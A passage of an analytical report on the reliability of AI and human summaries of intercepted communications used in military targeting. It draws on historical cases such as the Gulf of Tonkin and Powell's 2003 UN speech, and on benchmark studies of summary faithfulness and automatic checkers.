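Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing two days before CNN's story warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The ship incident is a fair example, because humans were in charge at every stage but had nearly finished preparing the boarding before anyone asked where the claim came from.

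### The note about the school in Minab

Information can also be lost when no summary is involved. In late February 2026, a missile strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. US targeters had classified the building as a naval facility. According to a Los Angeles Times report retold by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

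Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans rather than AI for the strike. The analyst recorded the warning, but the people choosing targets did not look where it was kept. Nothing public suggests that a machine summary omitted it.

A language model working only from the target database would have had the same problem, but software that searched both systems might have found the 2019 note in seconds. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hoped for something like this, including automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps that would flag oddities for a person to review. This is a good argument for using AI to look for contrary evidence, because a person can open the note and read it without having to trust the model's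 conclusions.

### Russian radio traffic in Ukraine

Early in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, many Russian units talked over unencrypted radios, and volunteers recorded them and posted the audio online. Will Knight described one attempt to process such recordings by machine in *As Russia Plots Its Next Move, an AI Listens to the Chatter* (Wired, 2022). Primer, an American company that sells AI to intelligence analysts, adapted its software to clean up the sound, transcribe and translate the Russian, and highlight statements that seemed relevant to the fighting. It also retrained some models to recognize soldiers' informal names for vehicles and weapons.

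This is close to the cascade that produces a machine summary of a call. But the description came from the company that sells the software, and it explains what the tool was built to do, not how often it was right. Knight wrote that it was unclear whether Ukrainian troops had intercepted the same communications. The article is evidence that the technology existed in 2022 and could handle real battlefield audio to some degree, but not that anyone used the output to choose a target. As with the Israeli systems, no outside study has measured how accurately Ukrainian forces' own tools process intercepts.

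The retraining was necessary because Russian soldiers use many terms that mean something else in ordinary Russian. A "two-hundredth" is a dead soldier and a "three-hundredth" a wounded one. "Little boxes" are armoured vehicles, and "cucumbers" can be shells, so a literal translation of a request for shells could appear to be about food. Numbers are a less obvious source of error. If a speaker reports "two three-hundredths", meaning two wounded men, recognition software that writes numbers as digits could produce something like "2 300", and a summary might then refer to 2,300 of something. Most Ukrainian analysts would spot this at once, but an English-speaking analyst with only the summary might not.

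Ukraine has one large advantage over Israel or the United States. A great many Ukrainians understand Russian well, so an analyst can often play a suspicious passage and check it without waiting for a linguist. Ukraine may not need the translation step at all, which is where the Israeli "payment" error occurred. Even good results in Ukraine would therefore not transfer easily to a force whose analysts can't follow the language, because far more mistakes might get through there even if the machine performed equally well.

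### Too few linguists

The case for these tools starts with a shortage of military personnel who are proficient in foreign languages. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026), by Michal Rahimi, reports that in 2016 fewer than 500 people across Britain's three armed services had professional working proficiency in a foreign language. It also reports that American guidelines call for at least 80% of special operations forces to have a minimum level of proficiency, but in 2023 only three of the Army's eight active-duty special operations formations met that target.

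These figures are somewhat old and cover language skills in general. Surely fewer people can follow a mumbled call in a particular dialect. A government can't fix the shortage quickly either. Rahimi traces the British shortage partly to 2004, when languages became voluntary in the national exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at 16. Within 20 years, modern languages made up less than 3% of A-levels, the exams at the end of school. Spending cuts after 2010 also reduced funding for military language programmes.

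The amount of speech makes the shortage worse. A hypothetical unit that monitors 100 radio channels around the clock, with someone talking on each a tenth of the time, would collect 240 hours of speech a day. Hearing all of it once would take 30 people listening for eight hours each. A unit with five linguists would miss most of it, and without machine summaries, realistically nobody would ever learn what was said in the missed calls.

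Rahimi nevertheless considers AI a false hope for wartime language needs. One reason to doubt that AI can meet them is that the linguists who could catch its errors are in short supply. If a force trains fewer linguists because machine output looks good, as Unit 8200 reportedly did when it cut its Arabic specialists, it will have fewer people to check a growing number of translations.

The shortage is also a much better argument for using machines to sort calls than for letting a summary support a nomination. Sorting involves every call, while a nomination may rest on only a few. If each nomination rested on three calls of three minutes, a linguist could listen to them in nine minutes, and to the calls for 1,000 nominations in 150 hours, or about 19 eight-hour shifts. In practice the work would take longer, because a careful listener would also want to hear earlier calls by the same people,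 and the linguists on duty might not know the right dialect. But a large military could plan for that work, whereas it could not have linguists listen to every call.

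## Documented cases of misleading intercept summaries made by people

Linguists who listen to a call can also misreport it, and human translations and gists have misled governments. In a few cases the records are public, so readers can compare the original, or an early translation of it, with the version that decision-makers received. The recent testimony from Israel and the United States does not allow this comparison.

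### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnamese naval bases, and Congress passed the resolution that authorized him to use military force in Vietnam as he saw fit.

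The second Gulf of Tonkin attack, reported on 4 August 1964, never happened. The NSA historian Robert Hanyok reviewed 122 intelligence products for *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a 2001 study that the agency declassified in 2005. He found that North Vietnam's navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. The American destroyers had fired at unreliable radar echoes, and most of the "torpedoes" on their sonar were noise from the ships' own sharp turns. Their commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, reported his doubts within hours. Much of the case that an attack had occurred then rested on intercepted messages.

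The first was a warning from Marines at a listening post in Phu Bai, South Vietnam, who had intercepted the opening part of a message to several boats and reported it as a plan to attack the American patrol. The text named no target. It contained the phrase "hanh quan", which the Marines read as "military operations" but which can also mean a long march or movement, or a voyage in the case of a boat. Navy analysts at San Miguel in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling. They gave their report a lower priority, and it came out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting. Herrick did not know that the attack plan was the Marines' interpretation. He passed it on as fact and added his own detail about the type of boat.

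The second was a translation that the NSA issued that afternoon. San Miguel had first translated the message as "We shot at two enemy airplanes and at least one was damaged" and "we sacrificed two comrades". In the NSA's version, the North Vietnamese had shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". The agency had also joined the message to a separate one, sent minutes later, about aircraft falling into the sea. Hanyok thinks that the first message referred to the fighting on 2 August and that the second described American flares and shells seen from a distance. Together, the two messages looked like a report on a battle that had just ended.

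The translation also left out the times at which the North Vietnamese had filed the message and the Americans had intercepted it. Those times would have shown that the North Vietnamese had probably written it before or just as the destroyers opened fire. Readers in Washington saw only the time of release, which was at least two and a half hours after the supposed battle.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff settled on five pieces of evidence that the attack had taken place, two of which came from this one translation. Johnson had approved a strike by 2 p.m. in Washington, about half an hour before the NSA released the translation, so it did not prompt the decision to retaliate. But it arrived just as Herrick's doubts were spreading, and it largely ended them. Hanyok finds it difficult to imagine the air strikes going ahead without the intercepts.

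Johnson wrote in his memoirs that experts had told him "two comrades" could mean two boats or two men, but the NSA's text gave only the first reading. The crisis team that wrote it probably had fewer than ten people, who worked shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of the linguists were barely a year or two out of language school. One linguist recalled that they had not been sure whether the message concerned that night. They decided it did because the times roughly matched, which Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss". The same linguist said nobody had forced them to change any words.

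### What the Tonkin summaries left out

Over the next few days, the NSA condensed the intercepts further. San Miguel had translated one order as "When ((you)) meet the enemy T333 must mobilize", where T333 was a torpedo boat. An NSA summary changed this to "Khoai had met the enemy", where Khoai was probably the squadron's commander. The summary thus reported a possible future clash as one that had already happened. The summaries did not cite their source reports, although the agency's rules required it, and Hanyok needed extensive research to find the originals.

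In October the NSA compiled a chronology of the incident that used only six of the 59 intelligence products relevant to 4 August. All six could be read as signs of aggression. The other 53 included reports on the salvage work, messages telling boats to stay away from the Americans, and evidence that the North Vietnamese did not know where the destroyers were. The six contained serious errors, since they included the Marines' warning and the NSA's merged translation. Omitting the other 53 was a separate failure from mistranslation, because it left readers without evidence to check the six against. The Senate committees that investigated the incident in 1968 and 1975 received material from the chronology, without the other 53 products.

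Nobody can now establish how "comrades" became "ships", because the decrypted Vietnamese text and San Miguel's full translation are missing from the NSA's archive. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, disputed the charge that analysts had mishandled the intercepts. He pointed out that the rules allowed staff to destroy raw intercepts after a final report. Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, answered that the missing items were numbered reports and their attachments, not raw traffic, and that no other numbered reports on the incident had disappeared. He also quoted a December 1967 memorandum in which the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that the original intercepts were in storage in Maryland. So for more than three years after the incident, somebody could have checked the Vietnamese text. In Hanyok's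 account, the people involved wanted to support the Navy's claim and passed on what fitted it, but he does not allege a conspiracy.

### Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, February 2003

The Tonkin analysts may have believed their translation, but Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, changed a sound one when he presented it. On 5 February 2003, he played recordings of intercepted Iraqi conversations to the UN Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. In one, from 30 January, an officer at Republican Guard headquarters spoke to an officer in the field about a coming inspection.

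The table compares the wording in the official text of Powell's *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council* (2003) with the State Department's own translation. *Colin Powell’s Own Staff Had Warned Him Against His War Lies*, from the anti-war group World Beyond War, reproduces that translation.

| State Department translation | Powell's version |
|---|---|
| "They are inspecting the ammunition you have." | "They are inspecting the ammunition you have, yes?" |
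| "For the possibility there are forbidden ammo." | The same words |
| "For the possibility there is by chance, forbidden ammo." | The same words, as a question |
| "we sent you a message to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas" | "we sent you a message yesterday to clean out all the areas" (he then names the scrap and abandoned areas) |
| No such line | "Make sure there is nothing there." |

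An army that intends to cooperate has good reason to inspect its scrap yards before inspectors arrive, but an order to "clean out" the yards suggests that there is something to remove. Powell told the Council that the exchange was part of a system of hiding things. The official text also includes "Remember the first message: evacuate it" in the officer's quoted words, while the White House (2003) transcript prints the remark as Powell's own, so a reader's idea of what the officer said depends partly on which version they read.

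The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) calls the added words fabricated evidence. It quotes Bob Woodward's book *Plan of Attack*, which says Powell decided to add his personal interpretation to the rehearsed script. Powell also quoted a suspicious line that was in the recording, an order to destroy the message after carrying it out, and The Intercept does not dispute it. The CIA later found that Iraqi commanders had set up committees that January to make sure their units "retained no evidence of old WMD", which could mean they were complying or clearing away evidence. An honest account of the call would have left the Council to weigh that ambiguity, but the added sentences removed it.

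The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, says Powell's staff had spent days at CIA headquarters reviewing each item for the speech. State Department analysts objected to a different intercept in the draft as "taken out of context" and "highly misleading", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell’s U.N. Speech on Iraq*. Such a review can test whether a translation supports a claim, but it offers little protection against words the speaker adds to the translation.

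In a second recording, an Iraqi colonel dictated an instruction to remove the expression "nerve agents" wherever it came up in the wireless instructions. Powell then acted out what he took this to mean: "Don't give any evidence that we have these horrible agents." Baker, in *The Proof Is in the Padding*, found that a news digest in the online magazine Slate had printed Powell's sentence as the Iraqi officer's own words. Baker checked the transcript only because the quotation seemed too incriminating to be true, so a less striking misquotation would probably have gone unnoticed.

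This was the easiest of the cases to check. The Arabic recording was public from the start, and the State Department had posted its translation on its website. After the journalist Gilbert Cranberg asked about the discrepancy, the translation disappeared from the site, though a copy remains in a web archive. Most of the audience still depended on the English they had just heard. A US military news report, DVIDS's *Powell at U.N.*, reported that the officer wanted to be sure the storage areas had been cleaned out. The speech was used to win support for invading Iraq, which was a much broader decision than a target nomination and rested on many other claims.

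### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, an American helicopter crew fired missiles at three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, part of a reconstruction of the strike, lists among them students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock, men looking for work in Iran, and people on their way to medical appointments.

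The published findings mostly concern what a drone crew saw on video, not what a linguist heard on a call, but the case is relevant because the officer who ordered the strike acted on other people's descriptions. A Predator crew at an air base in Nevada was watching the convoy, which was about seven miles from a village where US and Afghan troops were operating. The ground commander suspected that the convoy carried fighters coming to attack the troops.

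The military investigation found that observers had seen two children among the vehicles before the strike, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. The crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything but an attacking force, according to the investigating general, Timothy McHale, quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*. The command posts above the ground commander also failed to give him evidence and analysis about the vehicles, the Southeast Missourian reported in *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*.

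"Ignored" and "downplayed" describe different errors. A commander whose crew never mentions the children does not know that there is anything to ask about. If the crew mentions them as unlikely or unimportant, he can still ask for another look, which was possible in Uruzgan because the drone was still following the convoy. The analyst who reads that Khaled "will deliver the item" is like the commander who was never told about the children, since nothing in the sentence shows that the caller said "might".

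Investigators could reconstruct the case because the military had kept records of what was said around the strike. The Defense Department released the investigation file in May 2011, and *Uruzgan Investigation (Part 2 of 28)* (2011), from the civil-liberties group ACLU, is one part of it. The anti-war writer David Swanson notes that an incomplete transcript covers the hours before the attack and the minutes after it, but that he knows of no public video or audio recording of any drone killing. The public can therefore compare the crew's words with the investigators' findings but not with the video.

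### How machines compare

These records are good evidence that people drop doubts and slant what they pass on towards what the recipient expects. This also happens when no foreign language is involved. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the classified and public versions of the American intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes and found that "We judge that Iraq has continued" in the classified version had become "Iraq has continued" in the public one. Experimenters look for the same loss of hedges in text written by language models.

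However, the records give no error rate for human gists. Historians and investigators study the cases that ended in a war or a massacre, and nobody has counted the accurate gists in the NSA's files. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from Tonkin that linguists are as unreliable as machines, or from the ship incident of 2026 that machines are worse. To compare them, someone would have to have linguists and a model summarize the same calls, then check the summaries against the recordings.

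Some evidence supports the claim that a linguist can be questioned. Johnson's experts could explain that "comrades" had two readings, and a linguist could tell an interviewer years later about the coin toss. The written translation included neither detail. The claim that a model offers no substitute rests on argument rather than evidence, and it is only partly convincing. If an analyst asks a model why it wrote "ships", the model generates new text that may not describe what produced the first answer. But it can also reprocess the call in seconds and list other possible readings, and it does not get tired after 16 hours. A linguist's knowledge is also of little use unless somebody asks for it, and Herrick did not know there was anything to ask Phu Bai.

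The Tonkin record also shows why it helps to have two groups of people read the same message. Analysts at Phu Bai thought it described an attack, while those at San Miguel thought it described a refuelling. Anyone with both reports would have known that the meaning was in dispute. If both stations had used the same model, their reports would have been more likely to agree, and readers would have lost that warning. This is an inference, since no public record shows two listening posts using one model. A force could reduce the problem by running two different models on each call, which would cost far less than a second team of linguists.

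The concern about repetition is also an argument, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose three calls about one man contain the same slang word, and three linguists working separately each have a one in ten chance of misreading it. All three will misread it about once in a thousand times. Now suppose one model summarizes all three calls, and there is a one in ten chance that it always misreads this word. All three summaries will then be wrong one time in ten, and they will seem to confirm one another.

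Real cases fall between these extremes. Linguists in the same room share expectations, as the NSA's crisis team did, and a model may read a word differently when the surrounding conversation changes. A repeated error is also easier to correct than a hundred separate ones. Once engineers find the misread word, they can fix the model and run the old calls through it again, if the recordings still exist. Unit 8200 typically kept recordings for about a month.

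## Benchmark tests of whether summaries match their source

For years, researchers have counted errors in machine summaries by giving a model a large set of documents or conversations and checking each summary against its source. These tests, called benchmarks, provide error rates that officers' accounts and historical cases cannot. None of the benchmarks described here uses intercepted calls, so applying their results to a target file requires care.

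### Faithful to a liar

A summary is faithful if it contains only what its source supports, whether or not that is true. If a caller says he has heard that Khaled might bring something tomorrow, a summary reporting that he said so is faithful even if he is lying. "Khaled will deliver the item tomorrow" would be unfaithful even if Khaled did turn up with a parcel the next day, because nothing in the call justified that certainty. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine would be unfaithful whether or not the article was correct.

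Benchmarks measure faithfulness partly because a rater can judge it from the summary and its source text alone. The analyst has to work out whether the caller knew what he was talking about.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "viewpoint distortion" for a summary that presents a speaker's claim as fact, and found it in 20.8% of 192 summaries. The paper counts it separately from hallucination because it does little harm in some settings but is a problem in others, such as a conversation between a customer and a bank. By that reasoning it is a serious error in an intercept. Some other benchmarks don't count it at all, so the sentence about Khaled could lose marks for it in one test but not in another.

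### Contradiction, addition and omission

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) defines a faithfulness hallucination as content that contradicts or ignores information in the source, or fabricates information that isn't there. "Khaled can't come tomorrow" would contradict the call. "Khaled, a courier, might come tomorrow" would add something the call doesn't support. "They say Khaled might bring the thing tomorrow" would omit the condition about the road.

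In practice these categories overlap. The machine summary of the call, "Khaled will deliver the item tomorrow", omits the condition and so also reports an unconditional promise that the caller never made. One rater might record a missing detail and another an unsupported claim. Error rates from benchmarks with different rules for such cases are not directly comparable.

### How the score works

Older automatic scores, such as ROUGE, counted the words and phrases that a summary shared with a reference text. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) notes that such scores correlate poorly with human judgments of truthfulness. Counting shared words can miss a contradiction, since "Khaled will come" and "Khaled will not come" differ by one word.

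The usual method now is to split the summary into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and compare each claim with the source. Human raters can do the comparison, or an entailment model can, which is a program trained to estimate whether one text follows from another. It takes the source and one claim and returns a probability, which a cut-off such as 0.5 turns into a yes or a no. A general language model can do the same job if someone prompts it to. The score is then the supported share:

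faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

Suppose the summary of the call about Khaled contains ten claims. Eight are right: Samir phoned Adel, Adel is at home, his son is ill, the boy has a fever, Samir owns a van, Samir is short of money, he will visit on Friday, and Adel will wait in for Khaled. The other two claims, that the van is white and that Khaled will deliver the item tomorrow, are wrong. Samir said the van was grey. The score is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%.

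Correcting either the colour of the van or the claim about Khaled would raise the score to 90%. A wrong name would lower the score no more than a wrong adjective would. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of interview and meeting summaries, lists this equal weighting among its limitations.

Now suppose Adel also mentioned that his car wouldn't start. This is the only clue that "the thing" may be a battery, and the summary leaves it out. The score stays the same, because the formula counts only claims in the summary. A summary that said only "Samir phoned Adel" would score 100%. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) makes the same point about a model that refuses to answer any question. It also reports that when researchers told ChatGPT-5-mini not to make things up, its faithfulness rose in the same conditions in which it failed to find the facts it was asked for.

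Researchers therefore often report a second score, completeness. Someone lists the key facts in the source, and the score is the share of them that the summary contains. But the score depends on who decides which facts are key. The list would probably include the sick child but not the car, unless whoever wrote it already knew that an analyst might take Khaled for a courier.

### Early tests on conversations

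Much early research tested summaries of news articles, which are written for strangers, whereas people on the phone leave out whatever the other person already knows. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, had two linguists check summaries of short everyday dialogues. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained something the dialogue didn't support. Earlier research had found such errors in fewer than 5% of news summaries by GPT models.

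About 38% of the language models' errors were what the researchers call "circumstantial inferences", plausible conclusions without direct evidence in the dialogue. In one example, Greg asks Betsy to pick up Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 calls Johnny "their son". That is probably right, but neither says so. Such inferences made up only 1% of the errors of BART, an older and smaller model. Ferracane and colleagues consider some of these inferences reasonable in casual conversation, but warn that it is more serious to infer from talk of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes.

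"Khaled is a courier" would be an error of this kind. It is a reasonable guess about a man who is bringing something, and a reader is unlikely to question it because it makes the rest of the call easier to understand. Two men who know each other will leave a lot unsaid, so a model will have many opportunities to make similar guesses.

The models also mixed up speakers. Of their errors about who or what a statement referred to, 58% attributed information to the wrong source. In a summary of an intercepted conversation, this kind of error could attribute an offer to store a weapon to the man who refused.

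In *TofuEval*, professional linguists checked 1,479 summaries that five models wrote of 100 interviews and council meetings. When asked about a main topic, the best model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, made at least one error in 22% of interview summaries and 11% of meeting summaries. These rates rose to 27% for interviews and 20% for meetings when it was asked about a topic the speakers had barely mentioned. On such topics, several of the other models added outside information, while GPT-3.5-Turbo more often drifted off topic or occasionally replied that nobody had discussed the topic. An analyst is also asking about a marginal topic when he asks what two men said about weapons in a conversation that was mostly about a sick child.

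### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Those models are now several generations old. The largest recent test is *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 models each summarized 1,800 English conversations from six settings, producing 50,400 summaries. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split these into about 1.1 million claims and checked each against its conversation.

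The source conversations supported 96.4% of the claims in GPT-5's summaries, which covered 81.7% of the key facts. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 96.3% and 59.6%. GPT-5's summaries were therefore about as faithful as GPT-4o's but much more complete. The gap in coverage was widest for meetings, where GPT-4o captured 36.5% of the key facts and GPT-5 80.7%. This is important progress for intelligence work, because a reader can't look into a remark that the summary leaves out.

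Almost all the models were least faithful when summarizing everyday conversations, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to these being informal and open-ended. GPT-5 scored 98.2% on meetings but 93.1% on everyday conversations. The everyday conversations were short, usually between two people, and are probably the closest of the six settings to an intercepted phone call.

Models that reason before answering wrote more complete summaries, but not more faithful ones. The reasoning version of one large Qwen model scored 93.9% for faithfulness, against 95.3% for the ordinary version. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, reports a similar pattern on more than 7,700 written articles. It deemed 3.3% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite hallucinated, the lowest rate of any model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, reached 13.6%.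 However, in the conversation test by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite covered only 57.1% of the key facts, so a buyer who chose a model on its hallucination rate alone could get one that leaves out nearly half of them.

Tests with human raters give less reassuring figures. Ramnath and colleagues had annotators check Llama 3.3's summaries of chats between people and an AI assistant for ten kinds of error. They found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries. In 29.7%, the model had skipped an entire turn, usually from the middle of the conversation. Most types of error affected only one sentence on average, so the rest of the summary could be accurate. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, helped fund the work.

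*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used human raters to evaluate summaries of news, reports, medical papers and three kinds of conversation. GPT-4o scored 86.1% for faithfulness in English, ten points below its result in the 2026 test. The material was different, and the raters scored whole sentences, so one wrong claim made a sentence wrong. If a sentence contains four claims and each has a 96.3% chance of being right, the whole sentence has an 86% chance of being right (0.963⁴). The two results may therefore reflect similar performance.

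| Test | Model | Unit scored | Share without an unsupported statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5 | Single claim | 96.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o | Single claim | 96.3% |
| Min and colleagues (English) | GPT-4o | Sentence | 86.1% |
| Ramnath and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Whole summary | 29.7% |

For a target file, the accuracy of the whole summary usually matters most, because an analyst doesn't know which claim is wrong. At GPT-5's per-claim accuracy of 93.1% for everyday talk, a summary with ten claims would be free of errors about half the time (0.931¹⁰ = 0.49). This assumes that errors are independent, but they probably cluster in difficult calls, which would leave more of the other summaries free of errors.

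Omissions remain common in meeting summaries. In *MSRS* (2025), human raters examined 20 meeting summaries by GPT-4o and found that 35% lacked many critical details and 10% contained hallucinations. That sample is very small, but *You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (2025) also found omission to be a serious weakness, rating it at about 4 out of 5 for several models on a new set of English and German meetings. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) reduced both hallucination and omission by 2 points on a 5-point scale by having a model extract and rank facts before writing.

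Some low scores reflect the test more than the model. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 114 meetings for Cisco's Webex service. The best average accuracy was only 58.3%, while GPT-5.1 had the highest completeness score, at 88.6%. But the evaluation compared summaries with a structured list of points that other models had generated from the transcript, so a correct statement could presumably lose marks if the list lacked it.

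### People as a comparison

Few of these studies show whether a linguist would do better than a model. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human and model summaries on five datasets, using four automatic measures of factual accuracy. The human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. Earlier research had found that model summaries were more consistent with their sources than human ones.

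Both findings can be right. The newer study checked claims against outside sources of knowledge, so it measured whether they were true more than whether they matched the source. It argues that people usually add outside information on purpose, to give context, while models more often make it up. A test that checks summaries only against the source penalises both. It would mark down a linguist who wrote "the thing (probably the car battery he asked for on Sunday)" because the words in parentheses came from a different call, even though they are the most useful in the gist.

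### Automatic checkers

Most large benchmarks rely on software because human checking is slow. An armed force could use the same software to screen summaries before analysts read them. Cost need not prevent this, since MiniCheck, a small checker described in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, matched GPT-4's accuracy on one benchmark at roughly one four-hundredth of the cost. How many errors such a checker misses is a more difficult question.

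Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful items that a checker passes and the share of unfaithful items that it catches. Random guessing gives 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared many checkers with human labels on four datasets. GPT-4o had the best average, at 77.4%. On a set of summaries chosen because checkers had disagreed about them, no checker scored above 68.8%.

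The checker's score on the difficult set rose to 84% when it was shown other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. This works for a benchmark, which reuses its articles, but it would not help with a new intercept, because nobody has marked errors in summaries of that call.

The checker that Zhou and colleagues used did better, with a balanced accuracy of 87.1% on 120 summaries that people had also checked. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims the checker passed and the share of unsupported claims it caught. The checker flagged only about 5% of all claims, so it must have passed roughly 95% or more of the supported ones. If the 120 summaries were typical of the rest, it probably caught no more than about 80% of the unsupported ones. These misses lower the reported error rate, but false alarms raise it, so the true rate could be higher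 or lower than the published one.

Informal dialogue is difficult for checkers as well as for summarizers. On the chats in *DIAL-SUMMER*, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 67% and 68% at deciding whether a summary contained a hallucination. GPT-5 scored 78% at spotting a speaker's claim presented as fact, but only 55%, little better than guessing, at spotting words that changed the speaker's meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerated shifts in meaning that the human annotators did not. A checker might well miss a change from "bring the thing" to "deliver the item".

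*LLM-ReSum* (2026) tested 14 automatic measures on seven datasets and found that those designed to detect factual errors worked well on news but not reliably in specialised fields. Word-overlap scores failed badly on long documents. There is less evidence on other languages. Zhou and colleagues used only English, partly to avoid bias from comparing meanings across languages, but a checker would have to make that comparison between an Arabic call and an English summary.

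The human labels used to grade checkers also contain errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined four benchmarks in which raters had given each summary a single verdict. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but the raters often seemed to pass a summary if most of it was right. In one benchmark, five models all flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. An annotator reviewed a sample of 28 of those sentences and found that 22 were wrong. In another benchmark, the share of such summaries was only 2%.

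This affects the rankings, because a lenient checker can agree with lenient raters better than a strict one does. An officer who has to approve a summary as a whole does the same task as those raters, and may also approve the wrong statement about Khaled along with nine correct ones. Asking the officer to approve each claim separately would take longer but would probably catch more errors.

### From benchmarks to intercepts

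In the 2026 conversation test, 9.0% of the weakest model's claims were unsupported, compared with 3.6% of GPT-5's, and the difference in omissions was much larger. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better still. Many of the remaining errors are trivial, such as the colour of the van. For a clear English conversation about ordinary matters, a good model's summary is usually a reliable guide to what the speakers talked about.

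The benchmarks mostly use clean text, such as typed messages or finished transcripts, so the scores don't include errors from speech recognition. Even office calls can produce poor transcripts. Zhong and colleagues examined 2,178 Webex meetings over 30 days and found that 254 of them, or 12%, had transcripts that were both low in quality and noisy. An intercepted call from a moving car is unlikely to produce a cleaner transcript.

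Most of the tests are also in English. Min and colleagues translated their English sources into Chinese and had the models summarize them in Chinese. GPT-4o's faithfulness fell from 86.1% to 78.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 89.4% to 82.7%. *AraHalluEval* (2025) counts wrong names, wrong values, fabrications and unsupported inferences in Arabic summaries of documents. None of these studies measures faithfulness on phone calls in a spoken Arabic dialect.

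The subjects are also familiar. Council budgets, medical consultations and customer complaints resemble much of the text that models learn from, and a rater can usually tell what the speakers mean. If a caller says "the thing" and the summary says "the item", a rater who has only the call can't tell whether the change is a harmless paraphrase or a serious mistake. Raters disagree even on ordinary material. In the study by Min and colleagues, raters' agreement on the faithfulness of meeting summaries was 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

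Finally, a benchmark averages over all summaries, while an analyst looking for targets mainly reads the ones that seem suspicious. Because so few calls really concern weapons, even a rare error can account for much of what the analyst finds, as with the search for the mistranslated word for "payment".

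## Studies of how hedges and context get lost

Most benchmarks give a lost "might" the same weight as a wrong detail, such as the colour of a van. Some researchers have looked specifically at what happens to a speaker's or writer's doubts in a summary. They have mostly used scientific papers and medical records, where cautious wording is deliberate, but one recent experiment used transcripts of speech.

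### What makes a statement weaker than it looks

The lines in this table are invented. Each summary keeps most of the caller's words and still claims more than the caller did.

| Feature | What the caller says | What a careless summary says |
|---|---|---|
| Modal word | "Khaled might come." | Khaled will come. |
| Condition | "He'll bring it if the road's open." | He will bring it. |
| Reported speech | "They say he's got a van." | He has a van. |
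| Negation | "I don't think he has it." | He has it. |
| Question | "He's bringing it tomorrow?" | He is bringing it tomorrow. |
| Joke | "Be late again and I'll kill you." | The caller threatened to kill Adel. |
| Code word | "Did you get the rockets?" (their name for an energy drink) | The caller asked Adel about rockets. |
| Shared background | "Bring the thing I asked for." | The caller ordered an item. |

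A model can preserve hedges such as modal words, conditions and reported speech by copying a word or two. Recognizing a joke or a question may depend on tone, which the transcript lacks. The meaning of a code word or of "the thing" may not be in the recording. A summary of that one call couldn't supply the meaning, but it could warn the reader that the phrase is unclear.

### Doubt in spoken Arabic

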